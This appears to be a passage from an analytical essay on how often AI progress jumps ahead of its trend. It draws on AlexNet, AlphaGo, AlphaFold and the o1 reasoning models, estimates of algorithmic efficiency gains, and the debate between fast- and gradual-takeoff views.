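The most likely explanation is too little data. The earliest versions of the model learned from as few as 55 observations, which at the usual frequency would include only about six advances. With 24 indicators and so few advances, a model can easily fit coincidental patterns and then use them to predict later years. The data also changed. In 2016, nearly a third of the values for the new indicators were missing, compared with 11% in the years used for fitting, and the test covered twice as many product types as it had the year before.

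M'Hamdi and Jeong suggest sparse and changing data as possible causes but do not isolate their effects. Leaving out the two worst years roughly halved the average loss, and a more flexible type of model gave results similar to the original. The indicators also omitted prices and sales, which might have shown where demand was growing. People forecasting AI have even fewer past advances to learn from, so a model with many indicators could easily make the same mistake.

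### Algorithms and the closest comparison to AI

The history of algorithms is especially relevant because better software comes from better methods. Sherry and Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) traced 113 families of algorithms through textbooks and research papers, where a family is the known methods for solving one problem, such as sorting a list. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. For problems of moderate size, 30% to 43% of families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

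The size of an algorithmic gain depends on the size of the problem. Suppose an old method needs n² steps to process n items, and a new one needs n × log₂(n). For a thousand items, the new method is about 100 times as fast. For a million, it is about 50,000 times as fast. A discovery that looks minor in a small test can therefore make much larger problems practical to solve.

The 14% is a share of families over their whole history. It measures total improvement, which may have come in one step or several, so it can't be converted into a yearly chance of a jump.

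Of the four samples, the algorithm families are most like AI software, because once someone finds a better method, others can adopt it on hardware they already own, without building new factories or ships. The range of outcomes is also a reason for caution, since algorithms for half of the problems hardly improved while those for a few improved enormously. The resemblance is limited, because many classic algorithms solve exactly defined problems, and mathematicians can sometimes prove that no faster method exists. AI developers instead improve many parts of a training recipe at once and find out by experiment what works.

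The electronic components resemble AI in other ways. They belong to a competitive industry that spends heavily on research, and the sample covers many capabilities year by year. Of the four samples, it best shows how hard it is to predict when a particular capability will advance. The AI Impacts sample is the only one that measures jumps in years of prior trend, but most of its cases come from slower fields, and people chose them because they were dramatic. Its rate is most useful for checking claims that AI is about to gain a century of progress at once. A forecaster has to count jumps in AI itself to find out how often it gains a year of progress at once.

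## How often has AI itself jumped ahead of its trend?

Between 2012 and mid-2026, AI made three advances that clearly put it at least a year ahead of its earlier trend, and three more that did so only against some versions of that trend. Each of the clear advances was on a single task, either labelling photographs or predicting protein shapes. Among language models, the best candidates are the first reasoning models of late 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview was about a year and a half ahead of one version of the trend and two months ahead of another.

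### A rule for counting

An advance can count only if at least two earlier systems have scores on the same measure, because a rate of progress can't be calculated from fewer. The new system must also get at least one year ahead of the trend within about three months. Some contests take place only every year or two, so their results don't show how progress unfolded in between. In those, a winner counts if it finished far ahead of the other entries, since their scores show what the field could do by that date without it.

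To count as a jump, an advance must be at least one year ahead of the earlier trend. The strict rule requires that lead on every reasonable version of the trend, while the loose rule requires it on only one. Both rules include gains that came from extra hardware or had weaker forerunners, although a forecaster could have predicted many of them.

### AlexNet and image recognition

In the ImageNet competition, which began in 2010, researchers entered programs that label photographs. AlexNet won in 2012 with an error rate of 16.4%. Every other entry in the first three years had an error rate of at least 25%, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*.

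AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* records a best ImageNet error rate of 28.2% in 2010. The best in 2011 was about 25.8%. At that pace of 2.4 points a year, reaching AlexNet's 16.4% would have taken almost four more years. AlexNet reached it in one, in 2012, so it was about three years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts prefers scales on which halving a low error rate counts for more than cutting a point from a high one, and on those AlexNet was four or six years ahead, depending on the scale.

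A trend drawn through two points is unreliable, but AlexNet's passing the strict rule doesn't depend much on the exact figures. If progress is measured by the plain error rate, the 2011 winner would have needed a rate of about 24.3% to reduce AlexNet's lead to one year.

AlexNet was a software advance based on an old method, and new data and hardware made it practical. It is a convolutional neural network, which looks for the same small patterns all over a picture, and researchers had built one called LeNet by 1998. By 2012 they also had the large ImageNet collection of pictures, released in 2009, and graphics chips fast enough to train a bigger network on it.

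### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion at the board game Go in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Many people thought AlphaGo had come a decade early. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, replied that nobody had surveyed experts rigorously. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year off. Progress slowed for a while after his prediction, and Brundage thought AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of the trend just before it.

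*A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, gives rules for roughly converting a program's games against people into grades, with each stone of a head start counting as about one grade. Grades run from kyu for weaker players to dan for stronger ones. The leading program was at about 6-kyu in late 1997. In 2012 the program Zen, given a four-stone head start, beat a top professional, which puts it at about 5½ dan, some ten grades higher.

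That is a rate of about 0.7 grades a year. At that rate, the further 3½ grades that AlphaGo needed to match Lee would have taken about five years. They took four, so AlphaGo was about one year ahead of the trend. The lead grows to about two years if the calculation starts in 2013, when another program won with the same head start. AlphaGo's true lead may have been larger, because a win shows only that a program is at least as strong as its opponent.

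Much of AlphaGo's gain came from hardware, which alone lifted it from amateur to professional strength. The smallest version in DeepMind's tests used 48 processors and one graphics chip, and Brundage judged it only slightly better than the best earlier programs. The largest used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips.

However, software had made that hardware useful. According to computer-go.info, faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, until a new search method let programmers spread the work over many machines. Programmers began adding neural networks in late 2014, and Facebook's darkforest rose two to three grades within a few months, shortly before DeepMind announced AlphaGo's first victory.

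AlphaGo counts as a jump ahead of the trend only under the loose rule. There is no record of how strong earlier programs would have been on comparable hardware, and AlphaGo wasn't early by Yamashita's extrapolation.

### Two leaps in protein folding

In the CASP contest, held every two years, research groups predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. DeepMind won in 2018 with its first AlphaFold. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi estimated in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that it had made about 1.8 times the recent average progress between contests. That is 3.6 years of progress in two years, or 1.6 years ahead of the trend. The field had stagnated for a decade before the two previous contests, so measuring the trend over a longer period would make the lead larger.

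According to *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, by the blogger automatic-ally (2018), the runner-up improved by about the average amount. AlphaFold therefore narrowly passes the strict rule, since improving at 1.5 times the average pace would have put it exactly one year ahead. AlphaFold also had forerunners. The contest assessment *A further leap of improvement in tertiary structure prediction in CASP13* credits many groups with good models and says the gains built on earlier contests.

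Estimating how far ahead of the trend AlphaFold 2 was when it won in 2020 also requires assuming that the first AlphaFold's gain in score was 1.8 times the usual one. automatic-ally puts the best score on a 100-point accuracy scale at about 40 before the first AlphaFold and 58 after it. Under that assumption, the 18-point gain implies a usual rate of 5 points a year. KDnuggets' *A Summary of DeepMind’s Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* (2019) estimated that reliable accuracy of 85% was about four years away, even at AlphaFold's faster pace.

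Two years later, AlphaFold 2 did so well that the organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains, as AlQuraishi reports in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*. If "solved" means a score of at least 85, the score rose by at least 27 points in those two years. A 27-point gain would have taken 5.4 years at the usual rate, or three years at the first AlphaFold's rate of 9 points a year. So AlphaFold 2 was at least 3.4 years ahead of the older trend and about one year ahead of the newer one.

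AlphaFold 2 also finished far ahead of its rivals. Its average result was about 2.5 standard deviations above the typical group's, and 3.8 above on the hardest proteins, according to Blopig, a blog by protein researchers. It passes the strict rule. Both systems were mainly advances in software.

### The Transformer and GPT-3

Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind almost all of today's language models, in 2017. It fails both rules because no measure tracked progress before and after it on the many tasks it eventually changed. Its first results were in machine translation, and a jump there would have been little evidence of jumps on the other tasks. Better estimates of the Transformer's efficiency wouldn't solve this, because they measure how much compute the design saves, not how suddenly AI systems improved.

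OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, fails for a similar reason. Epoch AI lists an estimate of its training compute but no ECI score, because the public index starts in 2023. GPT-3 had a very similar design to its predecessor, GPT-2, but 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Even if GPT-3 had a score, most of its gain would probably come from extra compute.

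GPT-4 may have been a bigger step than any that followed, but the missing scores also prevent us from comparing it with an earlier trend. It led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023, while no later model up to June 2026 led for more than 98 days. Epoch AI has calculated a score for GPT-3.5, but one earlier score isn't enough to establish a trend.

### The first reasoning models

The first reasoning models are recent enough to test with scores from Epoch AI:

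| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.9 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 |

From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best score rose by 4.2 points in 1.27 years, or 3.3 points a year. o1-preview then raised it by another 5.9 points, which would have taken about 1.8 years at that rate. The rise took 84 days, or 0.23 years, so o1-preview was a little over a year and a half ahead of the trend.

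The result depends heavily on the earlier rate. Epoch AI fitted a separate line to models without reasoning, and its later estimate of the slope is 6 points a year. The news site Aigazine reports another Epoch AI fit, split by date, with a slope of 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The last column treats June to December 2024 as one advance.

| Baseline, in points a year | Lead of o1-preview in September | Lead of o1 in December, measured from June |
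|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 19 months | 41 months |
| 6 | 9 months | 20 months |
| 8.1 | 6 months | 13 months |
| 15 | 2 months | 4 months |

The slowest baseline is the least reliable because it uses only two models. Its rate comes from a rise of 4.2 points, but Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-4 alone spans 12 points, from 121.4 to 133.4. The baseline also starts from a model that was unusually far ahead, which makes the progress after it look slow. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored only 121.7, and a line from there to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises by 8.1 points a year.

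The fastest baseline includes the reasoning models themselves, so it can't show whether o1-preview should have surprised people in 2024, but it does show how unusual a similar gain would be now. At 15 points a year, a new model would have to gain almost 19 points in three months to count as a large advance. The frontier took nearly 14 months to gain 20 points, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Between o1 and June 2026, no record-setting model in Epoch AI's table beat the previous record by more than 3.4 points.

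Choosing a different model or scale doesn't settle the matter. o1-mini, which OpenAI released on the same day as o1-preview, scored slightly higher, at 136.6. On Ho and colleagues' scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and o1-mini 2.16. That puts o1-mini nearly two years ahead of the earlier trend if the trend is a line from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only nine months ahead at the fitted rate of 0.35 a year.

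Reasoning may not explain the whole rise either. In October 2024, six weeks after o1-preview, Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was not a reasoning model. It scored 134.3, 1.5 points lower than o1-preview. Measured from June against the slowest baseline, it was also almost a year ahead of the trend.

There is better evidence that the new method was a large advance in software. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, would have needed roughly ten times as much training compute to match its reasoning successors on mathematics and science tests. OpenAI probably used less than 20% more to train those successors. Epoch AI thinks this was plausibly a bigger gain than the Transformer brought, at least on those tests.

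*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates of how quickly software progress usually reduces the compute required, from a halving every eight months to a fourfold reduction each year. A tenfold gain would take 27 months at the slower rate and 20 at the faster one. Epoch AI attributes about half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the model thinking longer when it answers, which uses extra compute every time. Better training alone would then account for a factor of about three, or 10 to 13 months of progress.

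These figures are very rough, since comparisons of individual models gave factors between 1 and 100. The gain also varied by task, with essentially no improvement from reasoning on about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, and only slight progress in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken. On balance, the September models and o1 pass the loose rule but not the strict one. Measured from September, o1 was about 19 months ahead on the slowest baseline, but only six to nine months ahead on the two fitted earlier trends.

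### Three or six in fourteen years

| Advance | Lead over the earlier trend | Main source of the gain | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 3 to 6 years | Software, with new data and chips | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo, 2015–16 | None to a few years | Hardware and software | No | Yes |
| Transformer, 2017 | Unknown | Software | No | No |
| AlphaFold, 2018 | 1.6 years | Software | Yes | Yes |
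| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | At least 1 to 3.4 years | Software | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Unknown | Compute | No | No |
| o1-preview and o1-mini, September 2024 | 6 to 21 months | Software, with more compute per answer | No | Yes |
| o1, December 2024 | 6 to 19 months | Software, with more compute per answer | No | Yes |

From the start of 2012 to June 2026, AI jumped ahead of its trend three times by the strict count, or about once every five years, and six times by the loose count, or about once every two and a half years. On the ECI alone, which covers a little over three of those years, there were no jumps by the strict count and two by the loose count. Claude Mythos Preview, a candidate from 2026, has no score in Epoch AI's table.

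No year contained two large advances under the strict rule. Under the loose rule, 2024 contained two, o1-preview and o1, but OpenAI made both with the same new method, and o1 was the finished version of o1-preview. These two advances are better evidence that one breakthrough can produce several quick gains than that independent breakthroughs arrive together.

### Fame, hindsight and narrow measures

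The list began with memorable advances, and people remember when a machine beats a human. A program can do that without any change in its rate of progress. Brundage notes that human skill in Go may span a fairly narrow range, so a steadily improving program can pass quickly from amateur to champion.

Chess has a longer and more regular record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the ratings of the best programs on standard hardware from 1984 to 2018. It found very regular progress except for a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress at the previous rate. It found no jumps of ten years or more. People outside computer chess are more likely to remember 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using special hardware that the ratings don't cover.

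The count also can't be turned into a rate for a typical task, because the cases are famous ones. The three strict cases come from two tasks with about 29 combined years of observation since 2012, so the rate on those tasks was roughly 10% a year. If researchers had followed 50 tasks and found no other jumps, the rate would have been about 0.4% a year per task. Nobody has systematically searched the other tasks for jumps, so the true rate could be well above 0.4%.

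For the same reason, the strict count is weak evidence of how often AI as a whole leaps ahead. AlexNet didn't make computers better at Go, and AlphaFold 2 didn't make them better at writing. A forecaster has only the short ECI record for predicting jumps in general ability. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as it adds models and benchmarks, so today's trend differs somewhat from the one a forecaster could have drawn in 2024.

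Jumps are also hard to date, because an invention may take years to have much effect. LeNet, for example, preceded AlexNet by fourteen years. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* tests the idea that many of the most important algorithms bring large gains only when developers use a lot of compute. If so, a small experiment in the year of the invention would show little gain, and the jump would appear later, when someone could afford to train a larger model.

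Even the strict count depends on whether a model is dated by its announcement or its release. OpenAI announced its next reasoning model, o3, on 20 December 2024, three days after releasing o1, but didn't release it until April 2025. Epoch AI scores it at 147.1. If o3 is dated by its announcement, the frontier rose by 10.5 points in the 99 days after o1-mini, which puts it 12 months ahead of even the 8.1-point trend. That would just pass the strict rule and raise the count from three to four, if the model OpenAI announced in December was already as good as the one it released in April.

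## Can better software alone produce several large advances in a year?

Better software could produce a large advance on existing chips, and a company could put it to use within months. Getting two years ahead of the trend in one year, without extra hardware, would be much harder. On one central estimate, software would have to improve about five and a half times as fast as it has been. That estimate is very uncertain, and some researchers expect a single missing insight to make past rates irrelevant.

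### From new code to new abilities

Building a chip plant takes years, but engineers can change a training program in days and train a new model with it in weeks or months. A company can then copy the finished model, or faster software for running it, onto every suitable machine it owns.

Developers can improve the software for pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict text, and for reinforcement learning, which usually comes later. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens behaviour that earned a reward. Developers can also improve the data for both stages, the inference software that runs the finished model, and the tools around it, such as the harnesses for ARC-AGI-3.

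Gains from different software improvements can multiply. If better data cuts the compute needed for some ability to a third, and a better training method halves what remains, the developer needs a sixth of the original compute.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, examines how much cheaper it has become to train a model like GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, an open training program called nanochat produced a model about as good for $73, roughly 600 times cheaper. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, code tuned to the hardware 2.5, and better data 8. The three software factors multiply to 100, or slightly less than a doubling each year for seven years.

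### Three gains on the same chips

Suppose a leading company buys no chips for three months. In that time, a new pretraining method increases its training efficiency by a factor of 3, better data by a factor of 4, and better reinforcement learning by a factor of 5. If the gains multiply fully, the company's effective compute rises 60-fold.

In Ho and colleagues' model, multiplying effective compute by some factor raises ability by k × ln(factor), and they estimate k at 0.168. A 60-fold gain therefore raises ability by 0.168 × ln(60), or 0.69 units. At the long-run pace of 0.55 units a year, that would have taken 15 months. Only three months have passed, so the three improvements have put the company one year ahead of the trend and together amount to one large advance.

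The same formula gives the efficiency gain a company would need over a full year without new hardware. The last column compares the required pace with the 0.3 units a year that Ho and colleagues attribute to software.

| Lead over the trend after one year | Ability gained | Efficiency gain needed | Multiple of the usual software pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 units | 26-fold | 1.8 |
| One year | 1.10 units | 700-fold | 3.7 |
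| Two years | 1.65 units | 18,000-fold | 5.5 |
| Three years | 2.20 units | 490,000-fold | 7.3 |

If compute stopped growing, software would have to improve almost twice as fast as usual just to keep up with the trend, because growing compute normally supplies nearly half of the gain. If training compute instead kept growing about fourfold a year, as it has for notable models, each efficiency gain in the table could be about a quarter as large.

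These figures are rough. Ho and colleagues estimated k from only 12 of Meta's Llama models, in three families. The gain needed for one large advance in three months would range from 30-fold to 300-fold, depending on which family's value of k is used. Using the steeper trend since April 2024 would also raise the requirement from 60-fold to about 170-fold.

Gains also overlap, since two methods can fix the same weakness. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) combined several improvements to small language models. Multiplying the individual gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold increase in training efficiency, but the actual increase was 7.9-fold, about two thirds of the prediction on a logarithmic scale. If the three gains in the example overlapped as much, the combined gain would shrink from 60-fold to 16-fold, and the company would be about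 seven months ahead of the trend instead of twelve.

Efficiency gains on different tasks don't multiply. If one method makes training ten times as efficient for mathematics and another does the same for programming, the gain in each subject is a factor of 10, not 100.

### Measured rates of software progress

Most of the discussion relies on three estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which Ho also led, put it at about 3-fold. Ho and colleagues raised this to 6-fold in 2025. Later that year, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimated 16-fold to 60-fold in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

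| What the researchers measured | Yearly gain | Range | Time to halve the compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 8 months |
| Leading models, mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 5 months |
| Cheapest model to match an earlier one, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 200 | 2 to 3 months |

The last range is an 80% interval around Scher's overall estimate, which is 20-fold a year after taking other research into account. An Epoch AI essay, whose author worked on several of these estimates, gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thinks a gain of several-fold a year is likely, because the results of different methods are all consistent with it.

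These rates are all far below the 700-fold gain in the earlier table. Even the upper end of Scher's interval is below it, and his figure measures something different.

### Why the estimates differ

Scher measured how quickly later developers catch up. For each of several scores on a combined benchmark index, he found the first model to reach it and each later model that did so with less training compute. A line through those models gives the yearly fall in the compute required. Frontier progress depends instead on how much better the best model becomes when compute stays the same.

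Catching up is easier partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. According to Epoch AI, the small language model DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. That thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. The small model also doesn't exceed the larger one. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities but doesn't show how to reach new ones with the same compute, so a 60-fold rate of catching up can't be used in the frontier calculation above. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled.

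The years and training stages also differ. The 2024 study used a scaling law for loss in which each parameter and each piece of training text counts for more in later years. It covered only pretraining, and only up to 2023, before reasoning models. Scher's data include the effects of reasoning training but mostly leave out the compute it used. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which offsets some of the compute saved in training.

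The results of all three methods are sensitive to their assumptions. Ho and colleagues' result depends on how much of the improvement in scores they attribute to extra compute. Two of the Llama families imply that efficiency improves 4-fold or 5-fold a year. In the third, extra compute seemed to help less, so more of the improvement is attributed to software and the estimate rises to 20-fold. The 2024 study assumes that all companies have equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI reports a criticism by the researcher Parker Whitfill that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, with true growth perhaps as much as nine times slower.

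Even with good data, estimates of software progress depend on the choice of target. Researchers had found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, but Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that such figures vary with the target score. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so the gain from new methods looks small. If the target is hard, old methods might need an enormous amount of compute to reach it, and better software then seems to explain nearly all the progress.

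Scher's individual lines range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same threshold with, by Epoch AI's estimate, far less compute. The steep slope does not mean that anyone invented a tenfold saving in that week. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that Grok 3 and one Llama model accounted for most of the result. Scher removed both and still got 16-fold by the median and 44-fold by his weighted average, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Other objections remain, including that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks.

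Scher and the commenter disagreed less than they had seemed to once they made dated forecasts. Both predicted how little compute a model would need by 29 September 2026 to match a DeepSeek model released a year earlier. Scher's central figure implied a 20-fold reduction, and the commenter's implied about 13-fold.

### Where did the gains come from?

A tenfold efficiency gain every year is hard to reconcile with the visible changes developers have made. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but Epoch AI observes that the two models' designs are not that different.

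Better data probably explains part of the gap. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter those pages, generate artificial text for the tasks they care about, and pay experts to write examples. Epoch AI's essay suggests that data may account for most software progress, but nobody has measured its share well.

Scale may explain much of the rest. Gundlach and colleagues tested the best-known changes in model design by removing them from a small Transformer. Most changed the compute required by less than a factor of two, and together they changed it by less than a factor of ten. The 2024 study implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023.

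The researchers then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale because its loss fell faster as compute increased.

A simple formula shows how this happens. Suppose that the removable part of the loss falls as C^(−0.08) with the old method and C^(−0.10) with the new one, and that the two are equally good at C = 1. The new method then matches the old one with C^0.2 times less compute:

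| Compute used by the old method | Saving from the new method |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 1,000 | 4-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 16-fold |
| 1,000,000,000 | 63-fold |

In this example, someone who invents the new method and then only buys more chips will record a larger efficiency gain each year.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their own curves to the compute that developers used in 2023 and reconstructed a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the period:

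| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | Little or not at all |

Developers have to balance model size against training data when they spend a compute budget. OpenAI researchers published a rule in 2020 that favoured larger models, but a DeepMind team showed in 2022 that developers should use more text instead. This correction and the Transformer together account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

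The estimated rate of software progress therefore depends on what researchers compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large Transformers that use mixture of experts, a technique that runs only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

### Is hardware needed after all?

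If most of the measured gain came from scaling up a few inventions, software would improve more slowly once hardware stopped growing. The estimate of 0.3 units a year from software alone would then be too high, and every multiple in the table of required gains would be too low.

A shortage of compute could also slow the discovery of new methods. An invention that matters only at large scale will look unimpressive in a small test. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that some ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Researchers therefore need large experiments to find out which ideas work. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most clever methods would not exist if compute had stayed expensive, because researchers found them by trial and error.

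But the same results make a rare jump on existing hardware more plausible. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the scale of 2017, replacing an LSTM with a Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 77. That gain did not require new chip plants. Developers already have far more compute today, and if a comparable invention's advantage grew with scale in the same way, that extra compute would make its immediate effect larger.

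A company can increase its training compute without buying hardware by moving chips from serving customers to training. This lets it scale up a promising method, but it gives up income and can't repeat the move once all its chips are being used for training.

The evidence for scale dependence is limited. Gundlach and colleagues used models with at most 29 million parameters, and their 2023 figures extend the LSTM curve as a straight line to more than a hundred thousand times the compute they tested. Better settings for large LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The researchers ran no experiments on data and left out reinforcement learning and everything after 2023. Epoch AI also notes that abilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by old inventions used at larger scale. If new training tasks for reinforcement learning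 can keep producing such gains, compute is a weaker constraint than the history of the Transformer suggests.

Some software gains have firm limits. Byrnes points out that engineers can tune code until the chips do useful work nearly all the time, but they can't exceed 100%. They can also store each of a model's numbers in fewer bits, but they need at least one. A company that starts with careless code might gain a factor of 20 from such work, but only once.

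On balance, this evidence weakens the case that several years of ordinary software progress could happen in one year without more or better chips. It has much less bearing on the chance that someone finds an advance as important as the Transformer.

### The case for one missing insight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, has argued since before language models existed that AI could improve very suddenly. In the scenario associated with him, a small team with little compute builds a system that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Byrnes summarises this scenario in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) and defends most of it, but doesn't think self-improvement is necessary.

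Byrnes writes that no AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without people repeatedly stepping in, and he expects that language models never will be able to. Humans can do this, so some algorithm makes it possible. He believes that algorithm is fairly simple, for two reasons. The human genome is too small to contain a very long program for the brain. And humans invented farming, science and space rockets with the same brain design, though evolution hadn't prepared it for any of them.

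Much of the brain's outer layer, the cortex, consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes thinks they run more or less one learning algorithm. Dozens of theories about how it works contradict one another, and no simulation based on them does anything impressive. He concludes that a very powerful learning method has yet to be discovered.

He also expects it to need very little hardware. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch. Existing chips might then be enough to run hundreds of millions of such systems. Once the new approach shows any impressive results, he expects it to reach superintelligence after zero to 30 person-years of further research, whereas he reads *AI 2027* as assuming millions. A team of 360 people could do 30 person-years of work in a month.

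The brain shows that an efficient learning method is possible. It is weaker evidence that people can find one soon, or that the first version will work well. A short program can be extremely hard to discover, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years to search. Byrnes's estimates for training compute and research time also rest on his own judgements about how the brain works, and he acknowledges that theories in the field disagree.

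Another objection is that, with so much money at stake, somebody would already have found a much better approach if one existed. Byrnes, who associates this argument with Paul Christiano, accepts that profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that were possible years earlier, but he offers wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. Mathematicians have also failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize, yet the proof might still turn out to be short.

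The mistake in balancing model size and data is a useful test case for this dispute because it happened in AI itself. A simple correction worth a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale went unnoticed for about two years at well-funded companies. Byrnes suggests that the error was expensive to detect and mattered little until models became large. So competition took time to remove the mistake, but did so fairly soon after the correction became valuable. For a gain of several thousandfold to stay hidden, it would have to be much harder to find.

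Even a reader who accepts all of Byrnes's argument has little reason to expect the leap next year. He puts human-level AI "probably 5–25 years" away, counting from 2025. If the probability is spread evenly over the years from 2030 to 2050, it is about 5% a year.

### The case for continuity

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected AI to develop like farming or industry, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries. Each invention makes others possible, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. If intelligence also depends on many separate contributions, no single one can supply most of the gain.

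Christiano and Yudkowsky debated whether AI progress would be gradual in a series of discussions in 2021. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes Christiano as expecting continuous progress and Yudkowsky as expecting an abrupt change at around human-level ability. Christiano argues that new approaches usually start out worse than old ones, improve faster, and overtake them when the two are about equally good, so progress speeds up without a sudden jump. He guessed that big jumps account for roughly 10% of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, on algorithmic problems that people care about.

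His critics answered with the example of cars and horses. Early cars were poor, so they attracted little investment, which left engineers many easy improvements to make once cars became competitive. An investor who followed only horses could have missed the change until it was well under way. This is a good reason to watch weak rivals to the leading method, but anyone who looked at early cars could have measured how fast they were improving.

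Some methods are of no use for a task until they are good enough to complete it. An aircraft that could fly only part of the way across the Atlantic was no use for crossing it, and software methods that depend on scale could behave similarly. If the first developer to try a new method at full scale used far more compute than the method needs to outperform competing methods, the improvement would appear all at once.

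Katja Grace found that very large jumps were rare in past technologies. This supports Christiano's view as a starting assumption, but it doesn't rule out an exception.

Byrnes thinks that, apart from the Transformer and the corrected balance of model size and data, better learning algorithms have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018. This suggests that researchers get close to the best version of an approach quickly and then run out of large improvements, which is a reason to doubt that better algorithms will keep improving language models. Byrnes infers that a completely new approach would also reach its best version quickly, and sooner than language models did if it needed less compute to test. The same slow record can therefore support a forecast of gradual progress for the current approach and sudden progress for its successor.

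### Evidence that would separate the two views

The chance of an unusually fast year depends as much on the size of individual improvements as on their average rate. Suppose that software efficiency rises about tenfold in a typical year. If this comes from roughly 13 small, independent improvements of 1.2-fold each, arriving at random, the chance of a hundredfold gain in a year is less than one in a thousand. If the same long-run trend comes from tenfold breakthroughs that arrive once a year on average, the chance of two or more in a year, and so of at least a hundredfold gain, is 26%, and the chance of none is 37%. Even a year with a hundredfold software gain would end only about ten months ahead of the trend if compute grew fourfold as usual.

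In a 2025 passage that Byrnes quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that leading companies often find software gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. A dated list of these gains, with the scale at which each was tested, would be among the best evidence available, but companies would have to count carefully. Byrnes imagines a company whose chips do useful work 60% of the time. It buys more chips, the share drops to 40%, and engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might record a 1.5-fold software gain, although it has only recovered the efficiency it lost by expanding.

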